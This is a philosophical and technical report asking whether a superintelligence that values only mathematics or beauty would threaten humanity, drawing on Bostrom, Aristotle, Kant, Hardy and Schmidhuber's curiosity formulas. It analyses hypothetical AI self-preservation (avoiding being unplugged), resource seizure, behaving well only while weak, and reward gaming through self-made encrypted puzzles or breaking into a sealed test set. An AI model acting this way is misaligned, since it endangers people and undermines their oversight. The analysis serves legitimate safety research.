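# Would a superintelligence devoted to mathematics and beauty endanger humanity?

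## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It would prove theorems better than the best mathematicians, plan better than the best generals and persuade better than the best diplomats. People who fear such a mind mostly fear that nobody could stop it if its aims clashed with theirs. One reply is that we need not fear it because its aims would not clash with ours. On this view, animals seek conquest because they need food, territory and status, whereas a mind far above ours would have left those needs behind and would care about proofs and music.

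Part of this intuition has good support. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that an evolved creature, even an alien one, would probably have motives to do with food, injury, reproduction or perhaps reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake. So there is no particular reason to expect a machine to want territory. But the same reasoning applies to a love of proofs or music. The people who love them have human brains, and their tastes would not automatically carry over to a machine either. Bostrom's own examples of what an artificial mind might want are to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate ever more decimal places of pi, and to make as many paperclips as possible. Calculating pi is a mathematical goal, but not one that most mathematicians would share.

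The intuition also comes from how we picture scholars. A professor of number theory is harmless partly because of what she wants and partly because of what she can do: she commands no army and probably lacks the skill to run one. A superintelligence would not have that second safeguard, since a mind that was brilliant at mathematics and incompetent at everything else would not meet the definition. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. By the definition above, the proof is evidence about only one domain.

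### Goals and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. If a pianist practises scales only to play Schubert well, and wants nothing further from playing, then practising scales is an instrumental goal and playing Schubert well is a final one. The same activity can be a final goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another. One student may study geometry for love of it and another to pass an exam, and for a while an observer might not be able to tell them apart.

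In this report, a contemplative intellect is a superintelligence whose only final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, are understanding and the appreciation of mathematics or beauty. It could still have as many instrumental goals as any other agent.

Two of Bostrom's theses bear on what such minds would want and do. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a mind might design better reactors than any living engineer and want only an accurate count of the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible in principle, not how likely they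 are. A contemplative superintelligence is one of the possible combinations, so someone who expects superintelligences to love mathematics can accept the thesis and still argue that this is the kind that will arise.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may not value its own existence, but it has a reason to stay on because it can't produce more digits once someone switches it off.

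How much an agent wants matters as well as what it wants. A maximiser always prefers more of what it values. If it values knowing digits of pi, it will want another digit however many it has. A satiable goal can be fully or almost fully satisfied with limited resources. Knowing the first million digits of pi is such a goal, because an ordinary laptop can compute them.

One agent can fit both descriptions, even though they sound like opposites. Suppose that the value an agent gets from *r* units of computing power is 1 − (1/2)^*r*. One unit gives it half of the maximum value and ten units give it 99.9 per cent, so its goal is satiable in the "almost fully" sense. An eleventh unit would still add a little, so the agent would take it if it wanted nothing else and had nothing to lose by taking it.

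### What counts as a threat

In this report, a superintelligence is a threat to humanity if there is a serious chance that pursuing its goals would kill humans or take away their say over their own future. This definition doesn't require hatred or any other attitude to humans. A farmer who ploughs a meadow in May destroys the larks' nests in it, though he may never have noticed the larks and might have been sorry if he had. If a threat required ill will, a superintelligence that cared only about mathematics and beauty would be harmless by definition, even if its actions killed people.

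The possible outcomes also differ in how bad they are. Extinction means that no humans remain. Loss of control over the future means that humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but the superintelligence makes the decisions that matter in the long run, such as how much land and energy people have, whether they may settle beyond Earth, and whether they may build another mind to rival it. In the mildest case, the superintelligence ignores humans, who keep their world and their power to shape it but get no help curing their diseases. Of these outcomes, only extinction and loss of control make a superintelligence a threat.

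A mind is indifferent to humans if nothing it wants for its own sake concerns them. Whether it ignores them depends on what happens to them as it pursues its goals. The farmer is indifferent to the larks but does not leave them alone, because he wants the field. So a superintelligence that didn't care about us would not necessarily leave us alone, and some of the comfort in the opening intuition seems to come from confusing indifference with being ignored.

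### Four claims about safety

The thought that a superintelligence would be too high-minded to hurt anyone runs together four claims, which rest on different grounds and could be true or false separately:

- High intelligence brings intellectual goals.
- Deep understanding brings morality.
- Intellectual goals require nothing that humans need.
- A lover of truth or beauty would want humans to exist.

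The claim that intelligence brings intellectual goals is closest to the original intuition, but it does not by itself show that humanity would be safe. Suppose it is true in a very strong form, and every superintelligence ends up wanting nothing but digits of pi. Computing them takes matter and energy, and humans depend on the nearest supplies of both. The claim is compatible with a superintelligence taking those supplies or using an asteroid instead. The same reasoning applies if it wants Beethoven's late quartets rather than digits of pi.

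The question is still worth asking if intelligence as such brings no particular goals. In discussing how one might predict a superintelligence's motives, Bostrom mentions that designers might succeed in giving it the goal they intended, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. A laboratory could therefore deliberately build a superintelligence devoted to mathematics and beauty, believing it would be harmless, or could copy a mathematician's brain.

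Given a contemplative intellect, any one of the other three claims would establish safety, but only if it held in a very strong form.

If understanding brought correct moral beliefs and a motive to act on them that outweighed every other motive, and if morality forbids killing or subjugating humans, then a superintelligence with that understanding would be safe whatever else it wanted. This argument does not depend on the superintelligence having intellectual goals, so it would apply equally to one that wanted to make paperclips. If the moral motive were weaker, safety would no longer be guaranteed. A superintelligence that knew it was wrong to take the Earth's sunlight, and cared a little, might still take it.

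If a superintelligence's intellectual goals require nothing that humans need, it and humans have nothing to fight over. But "require" has to cover its instrumental goals as well as the contemplation itself. A mind that could do all its mathematics on one small computer might still want to be certain that nobody unplugs the computer, which would put it in conflict with the people who could. The claim also has to cover by-products, since the waste heat from a great deal of thinking could harm people even without any competition for resources. If the claim holds in all these respects, the mind has no reason to do more than ignore humans.

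If a superintelligence that loved truth or beauty wanted humans to exist, it would have a reason to protect them rather than just ignore them. But many versions of this claim are weak. The mind might want only a few humans, as a museum keeps a few specimens. It might want them only until it had learned what it could from them, or be content with good records of them. Humans would be safe in the full sense only if it wanted them alive and in charge of their own affairs, and wanted this more than anything else it could do with the same matter.

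A mind that needed very little and found humans mildly interesting could still be safe, even if neither fact would be enough alone. But that would depend on how little it needed and how much humans interested it, and the original intuition includes no estimate of either.

### Being good at mathematics and valuing it

AI systems now produce research mathematics in bulk, but this does not by itself show that they care about it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's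 computing.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised fourteen other texts. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Human readers must check the rest. One of these readers, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

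The evidence for the Riemann proof is stronger. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups certified the proof as correct a day later: the Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses it to formalise mathematics.

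This is strong evidence of skill but very weak evidence of a final goal, because people supplied the aim in both cases. OpenAI gave its model the problems. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

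An agent with almost any final goal would do mathematics if it served that goal. A superintelligence built to make paperclips would prove theorems about packing them into crates, and would do it superbly, because a superintelligence excels at nearly everything, including mathematics. Growing skill at proofs therefore cannot by itself support the claim that intelligence brings intellectual goals. Nor does a love of mathematics require great skill, since many amateurs love number theory and have never proved anything new.

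Mathematicians make a related distinction between proving theorems and understanding them. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston, who denied that mathematicians were trying to meet a quota of theorems and measured their success by whether people come to think more clearly. In the same column, another medallist, Terence Tao, compared the Riemann proof to strip-mining because mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it. A third, James Maynard, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, International Business Times reports.

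The certificate may not even match the explanation. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution. These complaints are about what humans have learned, and they leave open what, if anything, the models understood. But a contemplative intellect would want to understand the mathematics, not just accumulate certified theorems.

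A few observations look more like interest. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the narrower questions in the October release, and suggested that the model poses problems itself. It adds that OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. Anthropic writes that Claude "volunteered" to write up its findings on an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, and was "surprised" by them. That result was a by-product of a request to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the finish.

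A system that picks its own questions is perhaps a step closer to valuing mathematics than one that only answers other people's. But a model that invents problems because its operators asked for them is still carrying out a task. A model that has learned from mathematicians' writing may also offer to write a paper because mathematicians do, whatever goals it has, if any. Bostrom gives the example of a driver who complains that her car didn't want to start. Nobody seriously thinks the car has wants. Claude is a harder case, and its prose and offers of help don't settle whether it has them.

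A better test of devotion would be whether a system keeps working on a proof that nobody asked for and that its training never rewarded, when doing so means giving up something else it could have had. OpenAI's evaluation and Alpöge's project were meant to get problems solved, not to test this.

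## What it means to value contemplation

"Valuing mathematics" could mean wanting theorems to be proved, wanting to prove them oneself, or wanting to understand why they are true. A superintelligence that valued mathematics would act differently depending on which it meant. For example, if someone else proved the Riemann hypothesis, a person who wanted it proved would be satisfied, but a person who wanted to prove it himself would have lost his chance, and a person who wanted to understand why it is true might have to wait until somebody could explain the proof.

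### Five goals that could pass for a love of mathematics

The table separates five goals. The same distinctions apply to music or painting, so two rows cover beautiful things in general, including beautiful proofs.

| Goal | What would satisfy it | Is it satiable? | Own states or the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular theorem proved | A correct proof, whoever finds it | Yes, if a proof exists | The world |
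| As many truths as possible known | No finite number of truths | No, unless each further truth counts for less and less | Own states if the agent itself must know them, otherwise the world |
| Being engaged in thought oneself | Thinking now, and continuing to think | At any one moment, yes; over time, only if some length of life is enough | Own states |
| Beautiful things existing | Their existence, even if nobody sees them | Yes for a fixed list of things, no for "as many as possible" | The world |
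| Enjoying beautiful things when they appear | Taking pleasure in whatever turns up | Yes, if it doesn't matter how much turns up | Own states |

Wanting one conjecture proved is a modest goal only if a proof exists. Otherwise, the search could absorb any amount of effort. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a mind that wanted only a proof might search for a very long time before it found a counterexample. If it is true but does not follow from the axioms the mind uses, the search might never end.

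The goal of knowing as many truths as possible has the opposite problem, because a literal count is too easy to increase. A pocket calculator can do it by producing 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. Anyone who wants mathematical knowledge presumably wants deep or surprising truths, and would have to tell a machine what counts as deep.

It matters whether a goal concerns the agent's own states, because an agent can sometimes change those states without changing anything else. People occasionally dream that they have found a proof, feel delighted, and wake up to find that it was nonsense. A mind that wanted only the feeling of insight could give itself that feeling without doing any mathematics, while one that wanted to understand would also need the proof to be right. But the square root of 2 is irrational whether or not anyone knows it, so a mind that wanted to understand this fact could change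 only who understands it. A painting is different because somebody has to make it and preserve it.

A contemplative intellect wants to understand and appreciate things, so the goals that fit it best are being engaged in thought and enjoying beautiful things. Wanting truths to be known also fits if the mind itself must understand them. Wanting a theorem to be proved, no matter who proves it, doesn't fit, because the theorem could be proved without the mind understanding the proof. People who picture a superintelligence too high-minded to hurt anyone are probably picturing one absorbed in thought.

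### Aristotle's self-sufficient thinker

The best-known case for thinking that such a mind would need little comes from Aristotle. In Book X, chapters 7 and 8, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that the happiest human life is one of contemplation. Reece's *From the Dilemmatic Problem to the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness* describes Aristotelian contemplation as active reflection on a systematic grasp one already has of the first principles of reality. This differs from research, and Aristotle expects people who know to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. On this view, someone who goes for the hundredth time through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, seeing why each step holds, is doing something close to what Aristotle praises and doesn't need a new theorem to do it.

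Aristotle compares what people need to exercise different virtues. A just man needs other people to treat justly, a generous man needs money to give away, and a brave man needs power. A philosopher needs food and health like everyone else, but once he has them he can contemplate alone, and the wiser he is the better he can do it. Aristotle concedes that colleagues might help, but still considers the philosopher the most self-sufficient of these people. Possessions beyond the necessities may even hinder his thinking. Aristotle adds that happiness does not require many or great things, since we can act nobly "without ruling earth and sea".

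Aristotle then asks how the gods spend their time. He thinks it would be absurd for them to sign contracts or return deposits, and they have no bad appetites to restrain. Yet they are alive and must be doing something, and without action and production, only contemplation is left. His gods are therefore a precedent for the contemplative intellect.

How much of this carries over to a machine? The argument shows that an hour of contemplation requires few things. It does not show that a contemplator wants only a few hours of it. In humans, other limits do that work. Aristotle says that no human being is capable of continuous activity, and that things which delight us when they are new delight us less later on. A machine might have neither limit. He also says that contemplation is complete happiness only if it has a complete term of life, which gives a contemplator a reason to want its life to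 continue. And his concession about colleagues, a passing remark in his text, would matter a great deal to a maximiser, which would want anything that made its thinking better. (A machine also needs energy to think, a cost that Aristotle had no reason to consider.)

Aristotle's philosopher is also a decent neighbour, but not because he contemplates. Brown (2022) points out in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle* that the *Ethics* explains self-sufficiency in two ways. In Book I it means having enough for parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, because humans are born for citizenship. Book X emphasises what the philosopher can do by himself. The two explanations are compatible because the philosopher is also a human being who lives among others, and Aristotle says that he chooses to act virtuously in that capacity. A superintelligence would have no family or city, so this reason for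 acting virtuously might not apply to it.

### Ackrill's problem

J. L. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, found a worse difficulty. *Eudaimonia* is the Greek word that translators usually render as "happiness", though Ackrill thinks it means something closer to "the best possible life". Ackrill first published the lecture in 1974, and scholars have argued about the problem ever since. It runs roughly as follows:

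- Only contemplation is worth pursuing for its own sake.
- So an act is right to the extent that it promotes contemplation.
- A monstrous act could sometimes promote contemplation slightly more than any decent alternative.
- In such a case, the monstrous act is the right one.

Suppose a philosopher's aunt plans to leave him enough money to give up teaching. If he poisons her now instead of waiting, he gains a year of leisure to think. On these premises, her death counts against the plan only if it reduces contemplation, for instance because the police catch him. Counting everyone's contemplation, and not just his, makes little difference. The aunt's own philosophising would then be a reason not to kill her, but if she prefers to garden, none of her contemplation would be lost.

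Aristotle plainly admired justice, and this objection is to a view rather than to him. But Reece, who calls it the "immoralist objection", reports that several scholars, including John Cooper and Anthony Kenny, have admitted that Aristotle is an immoralist on their readings. Most others have tried to answer the objection, and the question for each answer is whether a mind with only contemplative goals could adopt it.

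Ackrill favoured the reading on which moral virtue is also part of the good life. It relies on a distinction that W. F. R. Hardie drew in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965) between a dominant end, which is one supreme activity, and an inclusive end, which has several activities as parts. Ackrill's example is that putting is part of playing golf, not a mere preliminary to it. Acting justly could likewise be part of living well and not just a means to it. Aristotle gives this reading some support in Book V of the *Ethics*, where, as Reece notes, he speaks of "happiness and its parts". If the reading is right, the philosopher who poisons his aunt damages his own good life, however much leisure he gains.

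The difficulty is then how to choose when the parts conflict. Ackrill thought Aristotle had no satisfying answer. Hirji, in *How Virtuous Actions are a Means to Contemplation*, explains why one is hard to find. If contemplation always takes priority, the theory is as extreme as before. If it doesn't, we need a principle for when something supremely valuable should give way to something less valuable. David Keyt proposes that people must meet the minimum requirements of moral duty before they are free to contemplate. One might skip a trivial duty to finish a train of thought, but one may not do something base.

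A contemplative intellect can't use either reply, because both give justice some value of its own, and by definition this mind has no final goal except understanding and appreciation. Its designers could add a goal of acting justly, which might be an excellent idea, but any safety would then come from that goal and not from the love of mathematics.

One possible reply is that virtue is a good way to get more contemplation. Richard Kraut holds that other people usually find out about unjust acts, so a philosopher does better by being just. The philosopher with the rich aunt, for example, would probably be caught if he wronged her, and a noisy prison is a bad place to contemplate. Kraut allows that there may be exceptions but expects them to be rare. Hirji finds this too optimistic and calls it "a highly defeasible reason" to be just. In *Practical Contemplation and Happiness in Aristotle's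 Nicomachean Ethics*, Romp (2024) similarly objects that if theoretical contemplation were all that mattered, the best character would be a "flexible" one, which did good only when that led to contemplation.

Kraut's argument is weaker for more powerful agents, because it relies on other people being able to discover an injustice and make the culprit regret it. A lone scholar in Athens had to take that possibility seriously. A superintelligence could probably hide what it did much better, and might have less to fear from anyone who found out. It would still behave well while it depended on human goodwill, but we could infer little from that about what it would do if the balance of power changed.

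Hirji proposes that virtuous actions, such as fighting a just war, promote the conditions that make contemplation possible, which are peace, security and freedom from necessity. This is meant as a standard for which actions are virtuous, not as a rule for daily decisions, and Hirji holds that acting from a virtuous character is also an end in itself. A mind that cared only about contemplation would not value virtuous action as an end in itself. It could agree that it needs peace and security, but it could seek them either by keeping its promises to its neighbours or by ensuring that it had no neighbours able to disturb it.

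Thomas Tuozzo looks for the benefit of virtue in how it affects the thinker's own mind. Temperance, for instance, frees people from the pain of unsatisfied desires and lets them attend to higher things. As Hirji replies, it is harder to see how courage or generosity would do this. The idea seems even less useful for a machine that never had bodily appetites.

Some philosophers reply by connecting virtue more closely to contemplation. Gabriel Richardson Lear argues that virtuous actions approximate contemplation because a person who acts well aims at a practical kind of truth. Hirji objects that this works better for courage than for generosity, since a generous person gives away money that could buy leisure. Romp goes further than Lear and argues that there are two kinds of contemplation, theoretical and practical. In the practical kind, a person helping a friend keeps in mind why helping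 is good. Someone devoted to truth would want practical truths as well as theoretical ones, and Romp thinks grasping the practical ones requires a virtuous character.

This argument looks more promising, since it appeals to something a contemplative intellect already wants. Romp tests it on an amoral scientist who contemplates the universe and takes no interest in how she should act. He answers that she isn't happy, because humans spend most of their lives in practical affairs and she would do nothing excellent in all that time. But a machine might do theoretical work all the time and have no practical affairs in which to lack virtue. The argument would then depend on the claim that nobody can understand practical truths without being virtuous. If a mind could understand why murder is wrong and be unmoved by it, it could contemplate that truth along with all the others without being virtuous.

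The argument can also be blocked without adding any new value. Its third premise assumes that more contemplation is available and that the agent wants it. A mind that already had all the contemplation it wanted, and was sure of keeping it, would gain nothing from a monstrous act. Having almost all it wanted would not be enough, because Ackrill's problem arises even if the act would increase contemplation only slightly. Aristotle's gods seem to meet both conditions. Whether a machine would depends on the exact form of its goal and on how safe it believed it was.

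### Pleasure without a stake

Perhaps the trouble comes from treating contemplation as something to promote. When we admire a waterfall, we don't usually want to do anything about it. Kant, in *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment*, treated this as the defining feature of judgements of beauty.

Some pleasures depend on the existence of their object. A hungry man's pleasure in a loaf of bread is like this, since an imaginary loaf won't feed him. Kant calls such a pleasure an interest, and says that it always involves desire. He holds that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it depends on what the observer makes of the object in his own mind, not on any stake in the object's existence. In Kant's example, a man asked whether a palace is beautiful might reply that he doesn't care for things made only to be stared at. Kant would let him say so, but it doesn't answer the question.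 Kant adds that he himself, alone on a desert island with a comfortable hut, would not bother to wish for a palace even if a wish were enough to produce one. He describes the judgement of taste as "simply contemplative".

A superintelligence with this attitude to everything sounds very safe. It could find both the Earth and a galaxy full of computers beautiful without wanting to turn one into the other. But the attitude probably can't be a goal, because having a goal means preferring some outcomes to others. Someone whose goal is a palace prefers, other things being equal, a world with the palace to a world without it. Disinterested pleasure in the palace involves no such preference. A mind with no other attitudes would admire whatever was in front of it and do nothing. It would not look for more beauty or mind being switched off. It would be harmless, but it would have no goals to apply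 its intelligence to, so its makers might never notice that it was superintelligent.

A mind that wants to have disinterested pleasures, however, has a goal like any other. A visitor to a gallery can enjoy a Vermeer without any wish to own it, and still vote for the gallery's funding because she wants more afternoons like this one. Her wish for such pleasures is an interest, even though her pleasure in the painting is disinterested. Kant's account doesn't rule this out, since he is describing what a judgement of beauty rests on, not everything the person who makes it may want. An agent with her wish would have reasons to protect paintings, acquire them or commission new ones.

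A designer might aim for something in between. Suppose a mind encounters *n* beautiful things and fully appreciates *m* of them. If it wants to maximize *m*, it has a reason to seek out more beauty and more time to enjoy it. If it wants to maximize the fraction *m/n*, ten out of ten is as good as a million out of a million, so it has no reason to go looking for more. The second goal is close to "enjoying beautiful things when they appear". But the mind could still raise the fraction by looking only at things that are easy to appreciate, or by getting more computing power to help with the hard ones. It would therefore be less passive than Kant's observer, though the fraction, unlike *m*, can't exceed 100 per cent.

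### Hardy's harmless mathematics

The British number theorist G. H. Hardy defended pure mathematics as harmless in *A Mathematician's Apology*, published in 1940. He admitted that some mathematics, such as ballistics, helps people wage war, but he thought it ugly and dull. He claimed that "real" mathematics, the deep and beautiful kind, had no effect on war. He gave number theory and relativity as examples, and thought it unlikely that anyone would find a military use for either for many years.

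This was a poor forecast. Number theory now underlies much of the cryptography that armies use to protect their messages, and the satellite navigation that guides missiles has to correct its clocks for relativity. Hardy might have replied that other people put the theorems to these uses, and that a mathematician who wanted only to understand the primes is hardly to blame.

Even if Hardy had been right, and no theorem in number theory had ever had a use, people could still be harmed by the production of number theory. The philosopher's rich aunt would still be dead even if the theorem he was working on were useless. Hardy had no reason to discuss this sort of harm, because the mathematicians he knew needed little more than paper, a library and a college salary, and could not have taken much more.

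Hardy's own ambition was not especially modest. He justified his life by saying that he had added something to knowledge and helped others to add more. That is closer to wanting as many truths as possible to be known than to Aristotle's enjoyment of truths already known, and it has no natural stopping point. The rest of his life kept it within bounds. He thought a mathematician could do only about four hours of creative work a day, and he loved cricket. A mind that cared about number theory as much as he did, but never tired and had no other interests, would have a reason to work the other twenty hours too, and to use anything else that would help it prove more.

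## Curiosity and beauty as formal goals

To build a machine that loves mathematics or beauty, a programmer would have to define what it should love. Several computer scientists have written such definitions for curiosity, and one of these definitions also covers beauty. They are precise enough for us to work out what an agent pursuing them would do, which is hard with Aristotle's account of contemplation or Kant's account of pleasure.

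### Beauty as a short description

The most ambitious attempt to formalize curiosity and beauty is by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on it since 1990. His *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* claims that science, art, music and jokes can all be explained by a single drive to find patterns one didn't already know.

If data have a pattern, an observer can store them in less space by storing the pattern. A million zeros would fill a long book, but "a million zeros" is three words. Schmidhuber defines the beauty of some data *D* for an observer *O* at time *t* as

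B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits *O* needs to encode *D* at time *t*)

so fewer bits mean more beauty. The number depends on what the observer already knows. In Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), one example is an observer who has seen many faces and remembers a typical one. To store a new face, she only has to record how it differs from the typical one, so a face that differs little is more beautiful to her. He adds that mathematicians find beauty in a proof that has a short description in the formal language they use.

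A pitch-dark room also has a very short description, and nobody wants to stare at it for long. Schmidhuber's answer is that beautiful things are not always interesting. He defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty changes:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t

Something is interesting while the observer is still finding shorter ways to describe it. A song she has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting. Schönberg's twelve-tone music puts many listeners off because they can't find its pattern, but people who have studied its principles tend to like it more.

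An agent that pursues interestingness needs a reward for improving its model of the world. Let *h*(≤ *t*) be everything the agent has observed and done up to time *t*, and let *p*(*t*) be its model at that time. Let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits it takes to write down the model *p* and correct its wrong predictions about *h*. The reward is then

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(≤ t + 1))

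The agent's reward is compression progress, the number of bits by which its description of its data shrinks when its model improves. The old and new models must describe the same data, so the agent gets no reward just because the world has become simpler. A separate part of the program chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the agent's life.

Suppose Schmidhuber's agent comes across the first 10,000 decimal digits of pi without knowing what they are. Each digit takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the list takes about 33,200 bits. The digits look random, and counting how often each one occurs won't help to compress them. If the agent then finds a 1,000-bit program that computes pi, the description shrinks to 1,000 bits, and the agent's reward is the roughly 32,200 bits saved. The next 10,000 digits bring no reward, because the agent's model already predicts them.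 The agent would therefore lose interest, whereas Bostrom's digit-calculating AI would still want those digits and every digit after them.

The agent could still get a little reward from pi by finding a shorter program that generates it. Schmidhuber also suggests a version of *C* that adds the logarithm of the model's running time, so halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit.

White noise never earns the agent a reward, because it has no pattern to find. A list of 10,000 truly random digits takes about 33,200 bits to store, however long the agent studies it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent can open red boxes, which contain new and easily learnable geometric patterns, or blue boxes, which contain white noise. It only has to learn to open the next red box. His first version of the theory, in 1990, could have kept rewarding the agent for opening blue boxes, because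 it rewarded prediction errors and noise produces them forever. In 1991 he changed the theory to reward improvement instead.

An agent with this goal is more like Hardy than like Aristotle's philosopher, because it would get no reward from going through Euclid's proof for the hundredth time. Whether its goal can be fully satisfied depends on whether new data keep arriving. The rewards from a fixed set of data add up to the total number of bits saved, so the total reward from 10,000 digits of pi can never exceed about 33,200 bits. But Schmidhuber points out that the agent can also act to generate new data and learn to compress them. It therefore loses interest in each thing it studies but keeps looking for more.

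The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on Schmidhuber's talk at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, doubted that the formula captures what people mean by beauty. It argued that even if there are fractals behind a Jackson Pollock painting, people admire the painting itself and not the simple equations. This objection matters for building a machine that cherishes beautiful things, because Schmidhuber's agent would look at a Pollock only until it had learned whatever patterns it could, and would then have no further use for it.

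### Predicting what will be interesting

Schmidhuber has since revised his definition of interestingness. *Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines it as the compression progress that an agent can expect from further engagement with something. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains that the definition uses expected progress because an agent has to choose a problem before working on it but can measure its progress only afterward.

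Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress predicts future progress. As a computer spends more time searching for a shorter description of some data, the length of the best description so far stays flat for a while, drops when the computer finds a new pattern, and then stays flat again. They prove that the probability of another drop falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows. The proof makes assumptions about which data are likely to occur, and how hopeful the agent should be depends on those assumptions. The same trends appeared in experiments on three very simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation.

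This suggests that an agent guided by expected progress would give up on hopeless problems. A mind that wanted only a proof of Goldbach's conjecture might search for one forever, but one that wanted compression progress would move on after long enough without any, though it would start another problem rather than stop working. Its choice of problems might also puzzle us. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that humans and artificial systems may not learn most from the same things, although they allow that general intelligences may eventually agree about what is interesting.

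### Manufactured puzzles

In the questions after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a better way to maximise compression progress than doing science would be to build a device that encrypts very regular data with a secret key and then reveals the key. People usually credit the objection to Yudkowsky, but Steve Rayhawk made a very similar one in the same year. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* sets out Rayhawk's version.

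Suppose the agent builds a box that picks a random 256-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million zeros, and displays the result. The output looks like noise, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. The box then displays the key. Now the agent can describe the same output as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes perhaps a few thousand bits. It earns almost a million bits, about thirty times as much as it earned for discovering how to compute pi, and it can do the same again with a new key.

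The agent really has found a shorter description of its history, which is what the formula rewards. Schmidhuber expected the reward to lead to science and art because, for humans, they are good ways to find new patterns. A superintelligence would look for the best way, and nothing in the formula ensures that the best way is science. Schmidhuber's newer definition doesn't help, since an agent that has just built such a box has excellent reason to expect progress soon.

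Looks points out that the trick depends on how heavily the agent penalizes computing time. With no penalty, the agent could describe the output as "try every key until one fits", plus just enough of the output to tell which key is right, so it would gain nothing from seeing the key. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, trying all 2^256 keys adds only about 256 bits to the description, so revealing the key saves a few hundred bits rather than a million. But no physical computer could try that many keys, and Schmidhuber meant his theory for agents with limited computing power, so the objection still works against agents that somebody might build.

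Looks suggests weighting progress differently for different kinds of data. For example, the weight could be zero for encrypted zeros and positive for books or human faces. The right weights would stop the trick, but somebody would have to choose them, and the agent's goal would no longer be curiosity in general. Looks admits that the result is less elegant.

A more recent proposal takes the choice of test data away from the agent. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, reward the agent for improving on a fixed, sealed set of data. If *E* is the model's error on this set and θ stands for the model's settings, the reward at step *t* is

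r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

If the error goes from 10 to 6, back up to 8 and then down to 5, the rewards are 4, −2 and 3, which add up to the overall improvement of 5. The agent therefore can't gain extra reward by forgetting things and relearning them, and it gets no reward for encrypted zeros unless they help it with the test. If the error can't fall below zero, the total reward can't exceed the starting error, so the goal is also satiable.

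In theory this answers the objection, but only if the test set stays sealed. A superintelligence that wanted a low error would have a reason to break into it, and nothing in the formula would prevent that.

### Agents that seek knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent is a formally defined agent whose only reward is learning which hypothesis about its environment is true. Orseau (2011) introduced the idea in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. His agent needs no teacher, and its goal is to explore its world completely.

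The agent's hypotheses are computer programs, each of which predicts what it will observe if it acts in a given way. It gives every program a weight, usually a higher one for a shorter program, and discards any program that makes a wrong prediction. Let ρ(*h*) be the total weight of the programs that still fit the history *h*. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the agent's utility as

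u(h) = −ρ(h)

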